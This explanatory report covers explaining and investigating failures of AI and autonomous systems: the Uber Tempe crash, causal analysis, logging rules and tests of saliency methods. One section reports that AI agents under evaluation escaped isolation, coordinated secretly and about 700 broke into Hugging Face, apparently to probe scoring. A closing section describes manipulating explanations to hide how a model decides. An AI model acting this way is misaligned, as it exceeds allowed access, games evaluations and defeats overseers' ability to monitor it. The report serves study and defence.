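However, an attribution for a single moment could not have revealed the discarded positions, because that fault lay in the rules that used the classifier's output and was visible only over a sequence of outputs. It also would not have shown the braking delay, the disabled Volvo system or the operator's phone use.

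Even the complete record does not determine which cause deserves the most emphasis. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. It also listed contributing causes: Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their growing complacency; the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs; and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

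Someone could accept all the logged facts and still rank Uber's decisions first among the causes. The NTSB itself found that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, especially when failures are rare. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Its test cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times, and its training covered pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, yet its software did not account for such crossings. How one ranks the causes depends partly on what one thinks a company may reasonably demand of a person hired to watch a machine.

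*Understanding and Formalizing Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kacianka and Pretschner, 2018) uses an example based on the crash to show how the answer can vary with the definition of accountability. It gives three definitions in formal logic. Under one, adapted from management practice, a party is accountable for an event if it is responsible for a component that caused the event, which requires knowing about the component and being able to correct its behaviour. Under another, taken from psychology, it is enough that someone might evaluate the component's actions.

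The management definition requires evidence of what each party knew. Kacianka and Pretschner observed that it was easiest to prove what the operator had done, and much harder to establish what Uber had known and when. This imbalance can distort an explanation built mainly from a vehicle's records. A camera pointed at the driver's seat records the operator's lapses of attention, but the vehicle's records don't show the decision to remove the second operator, which was made in an office months earlier.

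### Accountability layers

The Tempe investigators spent months comparing records from different parts of the car. In *Accountability Layers*, Gilpin proposes building some of that comparison into the system. She models the architecture on human organisations, in which committees with overlapping responsibilities question one another's reports.

Each subsystem first tests whether its own output is reasonable and explains the result. Neighbouring subsystems then exchange their findings continuously, so an error in one can show up as a disagreement with another. A component called a synthesizer reconciles the inconsistencies. If the system fails, the synthesizer can combine the subsystems' observations into a single account of what happened.

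The crash in Tempe shows how this might work. The classifier's sanity check could flag that one object had been classified as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle within three seconds. The path predictor could report that the object was stationary, while the tracker reported that something had been moving steadily to the right. The synthesizer would have to detect that these reports described the same object and could not all be true. Because the positions had changed smoothly and the labels had not, it could rely on the positions and conclude that an object of uncertain type was crossing the road. A useful account would also include the rejected reports so that an investigator could check the synthesizer's choice.

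Gilpin also describes using explanations to improve the model. The process involves experts in the subject and in explainability, and it produces newly learned labels.

The synthesizer's explanation could be coherent but false. If the camera and laser scanner both miss a person in dark clothing, every later subsystem may indicate that the road is empty, leaving no contradiction to reconcile. Developers can also build the same mistaken assumption into several sanity checks. Uber's developers had not planned for people crossing between junctions, so a check they wrote might have rejected a correct prediction that the woman would cross. A synthesizer that follows the majority could also reject the one correct output.

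Sanity checks can also raise false alarms, the problem that led Uber to delay braking. Engineers would have to test the architecture with planted faults, including faults shared by several subsystems, and count how often the final explanation identified the right fault. They should also keep the synthesizer's output separate from the original logs, or investigators might receive a tidy account without the evidence that contradicts it.

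### Actual causality

The simplest test of a cause is whether the event would have happened without it. This test fails when several causes are each sufficient. Suppose two arsonists drop lit matches in a dry forest, and either match alone would have burned it down. The fire would have happened without the first arsonist, and it would have happened without the second, so by this test neither caused it. Actual causality is a mathematical framework that counts both arsonists as causes in such cases. It is used to explain one past event, whereas most statistical work on causes uses many cases to predict what will happen in general.

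Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, applied the framework to a simulated car that a neural network steers around obstacles. They treat the network as a black box and rerun each crash with some obstacles removed. A sufficient explanation is a set of obstacles that still produces the crash when all the others are removed, but no longer does if any obstacles in the set are removed too.

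To adapt this idea to driving, the researchers keep the shape of the track fixed and exclude obstacles the car had not yet observed, since these could not have influenced it. They also require the same type of crash, which in their example means hitting the same obstacle. Without that rule, the search might remove an obstacle, cause the car to crash somewhere else, and wrongly count the new crash as an explanation of the old one.

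One of their algorithms tries every combination of the observed obstacles. This guarantees the smallest explanation, but each extra obstacle doubles the number of combinations. A faster algorithm first removes random groups of obstacles and notes which removals prevent the original crash. It uses these results to estimate each obstacle's degree of responsibility, 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest group that includes the obstacle and whose removal prevents the crash. It then starts with an empty track and adds obstacles in order of responsibility until the crash recurs. An optional last step searches within that set for a smaller explanation.

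Elimelech and colleagues tested the algorithms on 32 crashes in LiteRacer, a simple driving simulator. The table gives median results for the exhaustive search and for the faster algorithm with 200 random trials and the last step included.

| Obstacles on track | Obstacles in explanation | Runs, exhaustive search | Runs, faster algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 64 | 237 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 192 | 342 |
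| 12 | 3 | 1,024 | 335 |
| 15 | 3 | 1,152 | 399 |

The faster algorithm found explanations as small as those from the exhaustive search. It saved work only on the more crowded tracks, because the random trials added more work than they saved when there were few combinations to check. Without the last step, it needed little more than the 200 trials, but the median size of its explanations rose to between 5 and 7.5 obstacles.

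A sufficient explanation helps engineers reproduce a crash but may not tell them how to prevent it. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six obstacles. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to cause the crash, but removing only obstacle 3 would not prevent it, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough. Removing both 1 and 3 prevents the crash.

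They define a necessary explanation as a smallest set of obstacles whose removal from the original scene changes the outcome. The term is slightly misleading, since a crash can have several necessary explanations and engineers can choose among them. To find one, their algorithm estimates each obstacle's responsibility from 50 random trials, removes the highest-ranked obstacles until the outcome changes, and then puts back any it did not need to remove. It leaves the obstacle that the car hit in place, because removing it would prevent the crash but engineers would learn little from that.

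Yaacov and colleagues tested this algorithm on 15 track designs in LiteRacer and in MetaDrive, a more realistic simulator, with 100 failures for each design. In every setting it needed fewer runs than an exhaustive search, though the savings varied greatly. On one LiteRacer track with 18 obstacles, it needed 76 runs instead of 301, but on a curved MetaDrive track with 19 obstacles, it needed 324 instead of 340.

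They also used the explanations to search for counterfactuals in which moving obstacles slightly let the car avoid the failure. In LiteRacer, their method and random changes both always succeeded within 400 runs, but their method usually found smaller changes. In MetaDrive, their method did not always succeed, but it succeeded more often than random changes and more often than DeCaF, an earlier method that learns from past successes and failures.

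These methods give useful answers about an accident only if the investigator varies the right things. If an investigator of the Tempe crash varied only the objects on the road, the algorithm would find that the crash required the pedestrian, which is already known. Varying the design and staffing would be more informative. If the simulations and braking tests are right, either switching on Volvo's braking system or having an attentive operator would probably have prevented the crash. The disabled braking system and the inattentive operator would then each have a degree of responsibility of 1, the highest possible, where "responsibility" means causal influence and not blame. The NTSB treated the operator as the main cause and Uber's decisions as secondary, but the mathematics does not produce that ranking.

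An answer from actual causality can also be wrong because the simulation is wrong. Both 2026 papers assume that the same scene always produces the same drive, and that moving one obstacle leaves the others where they were. Neither assumption holds on a real street, where sensor readings vary and a cyclist may swerve around a parked van. The answer also depends on what counts as "the same failure". Under Yaacov and colleagues' definition, a change avoids the original failure even if the car then hits something else, so engineers have to check that the new drive is safe.

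### What the system must record

Investigators can reconstruct an accident only if they know what inputs the system received and what it did. EASA addresses this in its guidance for companies seeking approval of machine-learning systems in aviation. The guidance is not yet definitive, but it is a basis for future rules.

Objective EXP-08 requires the company to record the results of three automatic checks: whether the inputs are within the operational design domain (the stated range of conditions in which the system is meant to work), whether the outputs are within the expected performance limits, and whether the system's confidence in those outputs is high enough. Objective EXP-09 requires a means of recording and later retrieving the data needed to explain the system's behaviour and its interactions with the user.

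For accident investigation, EASA expects the data to meet several conditions:

- Recording starts automatically, no later than the system does, and continues for as long as it operates.
- Investigators can reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs, and identify any unexpected behaviour relevant to the accident.
- They can tell when communication or cooperation between the system and the user broke down, which may require voice recordings or images of the user's workstation.
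- On an aircraft, the memory survives a crash, keeps its data for long periods without power, and comes with a means of finding it.
- Investigators receive the tools and documents they need to convert the data into a readable form.

The Tempe car's records would have met much of this standard, including a view of the operator. They also included the software's changing classifications, which a record of inputs and outputs might omit. If investigators had only the sensor data and the commands to the brakes and steering, they would have had to replay the sensor data through exactly the same version of the software to recover those classifications. Companies should therefore preserve every version they deploy, and record intermediate results where a replay might not reproduce them.

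The reason for the braking delay came from Uber, not from a recording, and a company could misremember or misrepresent it. Dated design documents listing the alternatives considered would be better evidence, particularly for accountability and liability.

EASA expects companies to use recorded data before accidents as well, to detect deviations from expected behaviour and follow trends. Uber had the data to do this. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it examined some of its in-car videos and identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy, but it usually checked videos only after someone had reported a possible violation. The NTSB found no evidence that Uber had reviewed any video of the Tempe operator before the crash.

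### Inferring a motive from messages

When AI agents communicate in words, their records seem to show what the system was trying to do, which the Tempe log could not. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning and published its findings in August. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

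The records are strong evidence that the isolation failed and that the agents coordinated, but weaker evidence of their motive. Timed messages, matched with logs of the agents' actions, can show which agents communicated, what information they shared and what they did next. The motive is inferred from what the agents wrote, and an agent's stated reasons may not reflect what produced its actions. With hundreds of agents, different messages may also suggest different aims, so a single motive is at best a summary of the group.

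Investigators can test an inference about the agents' motive against their behaviour. Agents that want the answers should use them once they have access, while agents trying to understand the scoring should keep examining it even when they can get the answers. OpenAI could also repeat the evaluation in a sealed environment with the scoring method fully explained. If the agents tried to break out much less often, METR's interpretation would gain support. The motive affects which further precautions would help, such as explaining the scoring or guarding the answers more closely, but the agents' isolation needs fixing in either case.

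## How can one tell whether an explanation reflects the model?

Engineers seldom know beforehand which features a model used, so they have to check an attribution against the model's behaviour. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who knew what was important to a model would have no need to estimate it. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly. They damage the model and see whether the explanation changes, delete features and see whether the output changes, or apply the explanation method to a model they already understand.

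### Scrambling the weights or the labels

If replacing everything a network learned with random numbers leaves a heat map unchanged, the map cannot depend on what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They observed that an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, produces pictures very similar to some saliency maps, although it uses no model.

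The weight test took trained image networks, which process a picture in a series of layers, and replaced their learned weights with random ones. It started with the layer nearest the output and worked back until no learned weights remained. A variant randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. After each step, the saliency map was recomputed and compared with the original. One measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order of importance and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

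For the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a shoe might be labelled "shirt", and trained a new network on these images. By memorising them, the network matched the shuffled labels for more than 95 per cent of the training images, but it could only guess on new ones. If a method produces the same map for this network as for one trained on the true labels, the map contains no information about how images relate to labels.

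Suppose the weight test gives the obstacle alarm random weights, and its formula becomes 0.1 + 0.4R + 0.1C + 0.2RC. With both sensors on and the all-off baseline, the Shapley value changes from 0.4 to 0.5 for radar and from 0.5 to 0.2 for the camera. A display that lit up every active sensor would fail the test because it would look the same before and after.

Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM passed the tests. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed, and so did a method that combines it with Grad-CAM. The maps from these two methods did not change however much of the network the researchers randomised. In the label test, Guided Backpropagation's maps did change, but they still highlighted most of a handwritten digit and would have looked plausible to an analyst. Researchers had already used Guided Backpropagation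 in a system for detecting shadows in ultrasound scans.

The result for a third popular method depended on how one read the map. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The formula multiplies by the input, so the outline of a bird in one test picture remained visible after several rounds of randomization. When the researchers took absolute values, the maps still resembled the original, but when they kept the signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomized the top layers.

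A method that fails these tests is no use for debugging, since an engineer could not use it to tell a sound network from a ruined one. Passing shows only that the explanation depends on the weights in some way, not necessarily the right one. Binder, Weber and colleagues prove in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) that random noise scores almost perfectly on the test when it uses a standard measure of image similarity, because two patches of noise have nothing in common. The test therefore favours noisy methods, including the plain gradient. Several of these researchers had helped to develop layer-wise relevance propagation, which does poorly in the weight test, but their argument about noise does not depend on the merits of that method.

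They also show that a faithful explanation can fail the randomisation test. Randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones working. In one picture, the flat surface of a lake mattered little to the network both before and after they randomised every layer above the twelfth. If the intact layers do not respond to a region, nothing above them can respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave that region dark both times. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry information around a layer unchanged. In one such network, the outputs after randomisation still correlated with the original outputs, so an explanation that stayed similar would have been correct.

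*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified is sensitive to randomization. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task can distort the results, because it determines both the test images and what the trained network learns. For example, if every picture has a single object in the middle, a faithful map would highlight the object, but so would a map that merely followed the most prominent shape.

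The result of the weight test can depend on whether the layers are shuffled cumulatively or one at a time. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports the test for a new explanation method on one pair of images, a bee and a fly. When the researchers shuffled the layers' weights cumulatively from the top down, the correlation with the original map stayed between −0.24 and 0.28, a clear pass. When they shuffled one layer at a time, the correlation exceeded 0.5 for six of the eleven layers and reached 0.92 for the fourth. The explanation may not depend on the fourth layer, or shuffling that layer may hardly have changed the network. A tester can find out which by recording how much the network's outputs changed.

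### Removing features

Another way to check an attribution is to remove the features it ranks highest and run the model again. If the model relied on them, its score should fall more than it would if one removed the same number at random. An attribution is less likely to pass this test by accident, because a random ranking does not consistently put the features that matter at the top.

Even for the obstacle alarm, the results need careful reading. With both sensors on, the score is 1.0. Removing radar lowers it by 0.6, to 0.4, and removing the camera lowers it by 0.7, to 0.3. These falls add up to 1.3, but removing both sensors lowers the score by 0.9. The extra 0.4 comes from the term that needs both sensors. Removing either sensor eliminates this term, so adding the falls counts it twice. The Shapley values divide it equally between the sensors, so each value is 0.2 less than the corresponding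 fall. An engineer who graded the values against the falls would wrongly conclude that they understate each sensor's contribution.

Redundancy has the opposite effect. Imagine a second alarm that scores 1.0 if either sensor detects something and 0.1 otherwise. When both sensors detect something, removing either one leaves the score at 1.0. Both would therefore look unimportant in a test that removes one feature at a time, even though the alarm depends entirely on them. This case is common in safety-critical systems because engineers add backup sensors. Removing features in groups as well as one at a time reveals the redundancy.

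Removal can also create inputs that never occur. Suppose that the radar detects everything the camera detects, so the recorded data contain no case with the camera on and the radar off. Training could then produce any of three alarms, which the data cannot tell apart:

| Radar | Camera | In the data? | Original alarm | 0.1 + 0.2R + 0.7C | 0.1 + 0.2R + 0.7RC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Yes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
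| 1 | 0 | Yes | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 1 | Never | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

All three alarms behave identically on every recorded case, yet removing radar from the third row lowers the score by 0.6 in the original alarm, 0.2 in the next and 0.9 in the last. The test measures how each model extrapolates to a situation absent from its training data, and someone can exploit its behavior in such situations to deceive an explanation method.

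Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. If the radar can fail in service, the otherwise impossible row could occur, and engineers need to know what the alarm would do. The fall in the score is the right measurement for that purpose, but it is a poor guide to why the alarm sounded when the radar was working.

Replacing the removed feature with a value that is likely given the others avoids impossible inputs. In this data, a working camera detection always comes with a radar detection, so the program would set the radar back to 1 and the score would not fall in any of the three alarms. Sarpong and Commey note that the two ways of removing a feature agree only when the features are statistically independent, which readings from sensors that watch the same road are not.

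### Retraining after removal

For image networks, the unrealistic inputs are pictures with many pixels replaced by grey. Hooker and colleagues measured how much this replacement alone reduces accuracy. A standard network classified 76.68 per cent of ordinary test photographs correctly. When they greyed out 90 per cent of the pixels at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. But a new network trained on pictures altered in the same way got 63.53 per cent right. Most of the information was still there, and the original network had failed largely because it had not been trained on such pictures.

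They therefore proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"). A tester computes an attribution for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. The faster accuracy falls as more pixels are removed, the better the attribution method. Hooker and colleagues removed up to 90 per cent of each image's pixels, used three large collections of photographs, and trained five networks for each setting.

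Gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random or using an edge detector. Averaging the maps over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, did not help. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the maps before averaging them, and VarGrad, which uses their variance, did far better than random choice.

Retraining removes one source of error but adds another, because the retrained network is no longer the model that the attribution explained. Suppose an alarm has a radar and a camera that nearly always agree, but it uses only the radar. An attribution that gives the radar all the credit is correct. If the tester removes the radar data and retrains, however, the new alarm can switch to the camera and perform almost as well, so ROAR would rate a faithful attribution as worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this redundancy and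 suggest measuring accuracy at several levels of removal to find the point at which the last copy of the information disappears. On a collection of small photographs, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that accuracy did not fall for three methods, including Integrated Gradients, until 70 per cent of the pixels had been removed. Either poor attributions or redundant pixels could explain that result.

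A high ROAR score can also mislead. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives a minimal example with two features, in which the correct label is the value of one feature and the other is irrelevant. Some models rely on the irrelevant feature anyway. An attribution that faithfully marks the feature each model uses will sometimes mark the irrelevant one, and removing that feature leaves the label in the data. An attribution that always marks the relevant feature scores better, even though it is the same for every model. A method chosen for its ROAR score might therefore hide the models that rely on the wrong feature, which are the ones engineers want to find when debugging.

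The 2026 version of their paper shows how this happens with photographs. Blurring a finished map cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81, though some of the improvements were small. ROAD is a variant of ROAR that *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes as a response to the problems of filling removed pixels with a fixed value.

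The likely reason is the shape of the removed areas. Song and colleagues removed half the area of bird photographs at random, either as scattered pixels or as a single rectangle. Retrained networks were right 71 per cent of the time with scattered pixels missing and 28 per cent with a rectangle missing, although no model was used to select what to remove in either case. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that the two best-performing methods in their experiments seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed more scattered pixels. Some of the advantage of those two methods may therefore come from the shape of their maps.

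The tests so far rank the same methods differently. The table combines the weight test of Adebayo and colleagues, the ROAR results, and a removal test in which Binder and colleagues covered parts of the picture with a blurred copy and did not retrain the model.

| Method | Scrambled weights | Removal without retraining | Removal with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | Passes | Clearly worse than Guided Backpropagation | No better than random |
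| Integrated Gradients | Passes if one keeps the signs | Clearly worse than Guided Backpropagation | No better than random |
| Guided Backpropagation | Fails | Better than the other two | No better than random |

A manufacturer could make any of these methods look acceptable or hopeless by choosing which single column to report, although all three do badly in the last column. An approval body should ask which test a manufacturer chose, and why, before giving weight to a pass.

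### Models with a known answer

A direct check is to explain a model whose workings the tester already knows. The difficulty is making sure that the known answer concerns the model, and not just the data. Hooker and colleagues checked ROAR itself on artificial data with 16 features:

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10, with the label positive when z > 0

Only four of the 16 features carry information about z, because the vector a is zero for the rest. The noise η affects all 16, and ε is further noise. The researchers then tried the worst possible ranking, which put the twelve uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed those features, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until they had removed all twelve, or 75 per cent of the features.

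They concluded that retraining gives the right verdict, but the formula is also consistent with another interpretation. Because η affects every feature, a model can use the twelve uninformative features to estimate the noise and subtract it from the other four. A least-squares model like theirs will generally do this. In that case, the original model did rely on the "uninformative" features, and the quick fall without retraining correctly measured that reliance. After retraining, the model could cancel the noise using only the four remaining features. The ranking was therefore wrong about where the information lay in the data, but it may still have been right about which features the model used.

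Localisation tests, which use the outline of an object as the correct answer, run a similar risk. A map scores well if its bright areas fall on the horse or the dog. But if a network recognises horses by a source tag, a faithful map would highlight the tag and score badly. Localisation measures plausibility, unless the tester has separately shown that the network uses the object. This limits what one can conclude from *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), which mainly finds that larger image networks do not reliably get better maps by this standard.

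In the same study's weight test, the researchers gave ten randomly chosen layers new random weights and scored the change as one minus the absolute correlation between the old and new maps. Noise would score near the top on this scale too, and a map whose signs all flipped would count as unchanged. Ten layers are also a larger share of a small network than of a large one, so comparisons between network sizes need caution.

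The obstacle alarm avoids these problems because its formula is the model. For trained networks, engineers can plant a fault and confirm that the network relies on it, as researchers did when they tested whether people could find such faults. If an explanation method then reveals the fault, it works for that model and that kind of fault. The test is too easy on very simple models. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, note that most attribution methods are right about linear models, so success on a linear model is little evidence that a method will work on a network that is far from linear.

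Bilodeau and colleagues obtained known answers for ordinary trained networks by querying them. They made 20 copies of an input, varied one feature across the copies by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction, and recorded the outputs. From these they could tell whether raising the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. They then tried to answer the same two questions from attributions alone, for ten networks on each of eight datasets.

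SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than random guessing in almost every case. On the five tabular datasets, such as credit applications, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On the three image datasets, every method performed close to random guessing. The image results are less worrying because the researchers treated each pixel as a separate feature, and engineers rarely ask about a single pixel. The tabular data is more like a panel of sensor readings, so the failure of SHAP and Integrated Gradients on it is more concerning.

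### An impossibility theorem

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues explains why SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail. It covers methods that, like these two, are both complete and linear, properties that users often regard as strengths. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear, in their sense, if, for a model that adds up separate functions of each feature, it gives each feature the same attribution that the feature's function would get alone.

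Even with only one input, two models can have the same attribution but respond differently to a change in that input. Suppose a chemical plant's shutdown system computes a danger score from a pressure reading of 10 bar, with a baseline of 0 bar. In one model, the score rises steadily from 0 at 0 bar to 1 at 10 bar and continues to rise beyond that. In another, it rises from 0 to 2 at 5 bar, then falls, passing through 1 at 10 bar. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the change in score from the baseline, which is 1 in both models. Yet a little more pressure would raise the score in the first model and lower it in the second. An engineer who sees only the attribution cannot tell which model the plant uses. Nor does an attribution of zero show that the score is insensitive to pressure, because the score may be the same at 0 and 10 bar but change steeply around 10.

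The general result concerns any rule for deciding, from the attribution alone, between two ways a model might behave near an input. Let the rule's sensitivity be the lowest probability with which it detects the behaviour in any model that has it, and its specificity the lowest probability with which it clears any model that has the other behaviour. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is what one could achieve by tossing a suitably weighted coin. If a rule detects every model that is sensitive to a watermark on an X-ray at least 90 per cent of the time, there will be a model that ignores the watermark and that the rule clears no more than 10 per cent of the time.

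The theorem makes three assumptions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, although a similar proof would work for a feature with more than a few discrete values. The baseline must include values outside the range that the engineer is asking about. The class of possible models must be able to combine any behaviour near the input with straight-line behaviour elsewhere, which neural networks of moderate size can do.

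The theorem covers the worst case, so it does not mean that every attribution is wrong, and a trained network need not resemble the awkward models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues partly answer this second point with a very simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x with a drawn at random. For suitable baselines, the attribution has the wrong sign for between a quarter and half of these models. Their experiments support the same conclusion. The theorem also does not prove that attribution methods must disagree with one another, although Sarpong and Commey describe it that way. Two complete and linear methods can agree perfectly and be equally uninformative about how the model behaves near the input.

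The theorem does not apply in several situations. If the engineer has good reason to believe that the model is linear, the attributions are reliable. The plain gradient is also an exception, because it is neither complete nor dependent on a baseline. It correctly describes the effect of very small changes, but not larger ones. Nor does the theorem cover baselines close to the actual input, though the usual choices, such as an all-black image, are far from it. The obstacle alarm is an exception because each sensor has only two states and anyone can read the formula.

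Repeated queries escape it too, since they measure the behaviour directly. To find out whether an output is sensitive to one feature, a tester can try n random values within a distance δ. If the output cannot change faster than L times the change in the feature, and the tester wants to detect any change of at least ε, the chance of detecting it is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and there are no false alarms. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a 92 per cent chance. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that the tester varies together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 queries for a chance of over 90 per cent. That is affordable before deployment for one suspected watermark, but not for every combination of pixels in a scan.

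### Disagreement and agreement between methods

When querying everything is impractical, one can run several explanation methods and check whether they agree, but they often do not. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks in 2022 and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same output. Two rankings of five features have a correlation of 0.5 if they are identical except that the first and third features are swapped and the fourth and fifth are swapped. A clinician would then see a different main reason for the same recommendation depending on which method the supplier had installed.

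Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose to make agreement a requirement. They borrow the idea from the sciences, where a result is more credible if several methods with different weaknesses all produce it. The biologist Richard Levins called truth "the intersection of independent lies". Their condition for explanatory robustness is that two methods with the same goal give nearly the same explanation of an input and output z:

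d(X(z), φ(X̂(z))) < ε

Here X and X̂ are the two explanations, φ converts one into a form comparable with the other, d measures how far apart they are, and ε is a tolerance that depends on the context. The methods must also give different explanations for clearly different cases, since methods that produced the same picture for every case would always agree.

Schuster and Boge add that agreement between methods is not enough, because all of them may be wrong. Before methods are compared, each must give similar explanations for similar models and inputs, and different explanations for different ones. Guided Backpropagation would not qualify for comparison because it failed the weight test. The proposal is purely conceptual. Schuster and Boge acknowledge that existing studies show only that failing these conditions is a bad sign, and that researchers still have to find out how strongly meeting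 them correlates with correctness.

Agreement between explanation methods is stronger evidence when their errors are more independent. Suppose each of three methods is wrong in 20 per cent of cases. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together in 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent, of cases. If their errors share one cause, all three can be wrong together in as many as 20 per cent of cases, and their agreement then adds nothing to the evidence from one method.

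Popular methods share assumptions, so they can agree without confirming a claim about the model. For the obstacle alarm with the all-off baseline, Integrated Gradients, Shapley values, Kernel SHAP and equally weighted LIME all give 0.4 for radar and 0.5 for the camera. This agreement doesn't show that radar alone would sound the alarm, and it would not. The four methods agree because they all treat a sensor that is off as absent and divide the joint term equally. Neither convention concerns what one sensor does without the other. In the pressure example, all complete methods agree because completeness allows only one number.

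Two methods can give different attributions for the alarm and both be correct if they use different baselines. Schuster and Boge require methods to have the same goal before they are compared, but "explain this output" is too vague to guarantee that they do. Testers should first give the methods the same baseline and the same question. If the results still differ, at least one method is unsuitable for that question or its approximation is poor, and a few direct queries to the model can often show which.

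## Can an explanation be changed without changing the decision?

The tests so far dealt with explanations that nobody had tried to falsify. Someone can also make an explanation misleading on purpose, and how they can do it depends on what they control. An outsider who can alter the input, such as an image file that a hospital's software reads, can change which regions a heat map highlights without changing the diagnosis. A developer, or an intruder with access to the training process, can build a model whose explanations hide how it decides. A provider who alters neither the input nor the model can compute several explanations and hand over the most favourable one.

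### Altering the input

Gradients are easy to disturb because most networks contain sharp corners, where the slope changes abruptly. For example, a plant controller might use the higher of two temperature readings, max(x, y). When x is 1.00 and y is 0.99, the output follows x alone, so the gradient is 1 for x and 0 for y. If y rises to 1.01, the output rises by only 0.01, but the gradient becomes 0 for x and 1 for y, which moves the whole attribution from x to y.

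Image networks contain huge numbers of similar corners because their standard switching element, the ReLU, outputs max(0, z). A slight change to a picture pushes some ReLUs past their corners, and each crossing changes the gradient.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, were the first to attack explanations in this way. They describe the weakness with the matrix of second derivatives, H, which measures how fast the gradient itself changes. If S is the score and δ a small change to the input, then

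∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ Hδ

For a linear model, H is zero, so the gradient cannot change. In the simplest non-linear model, S = g(wᵀx), the gradient changes in proportion to wᵀδ. If an attacker changes every input by ε, matching the sign of its weight, wᵀδ equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With d equal weights whose squares add up to 1, that sum is √d. A change of 0.01 in every input then shifts wᵀx by 0.1 for a panel of 100 sensor readings, but by 3.9 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels (150,528 input values). In this model, the change also alters the output, so an attacker could not alter the explanation alone. In deeper networks, the change that most disturbs the explanation can differ from the one that most disturbs the output.

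Ghorbani and colleagues tested the attack on 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly. Their program altered each picture in up to 300 small steps, each chosen to move the saliency map as far as possible, and kept only results with the same predicted label. In one picture of a trailer truck, the map moved to a cloud above the truck. They also attacked explanations that list the most influential training examples. On 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers, only two of the five most influential examples, on average, stayed in the top five.

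Even when the researchers changed the image at random, moving every pixel value up or down by 8 units, the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30 per cent on average. A clinician would see less difference than this figure suggests, because the overall shape of the maps did not change substantially. A map that shifts by a pixel or two can lose most of its overlap while still highlighting the same part of the lung.

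Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can also choose what the new map will look like. Their program searches for an altered image x′ that minimises

‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

where h is the explanation, hᵗ is the map the attacker wants, g is the network's output, and γ sets how strongly the search protects that output. They gave a picture of a dog the heat map of a cat, and made another map spell out that someone had manipulated it. The attack worked on six explanation methods and four types of network. In the main experiment, with 100 images per method, no classification changed and the outputs typically moved by about a thousandth.

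These attacks need the network's weights. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) describes a one-step attack that involves no search and needs only the model's predictions and explanations and a supply of other images. The attack finds the class that the model ranks second for the original image, takes another image that the model confidently assigns to that class, and faintly blends that image's most influential pixels into the original.

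The results depend heavily on the network. The table shows how much the attack changed the explanation, as a percentage of the original attributions, when it altered a tenth of the available features with a blending weight of 0.06. The explanations came from a version of SHAP for deep networks.

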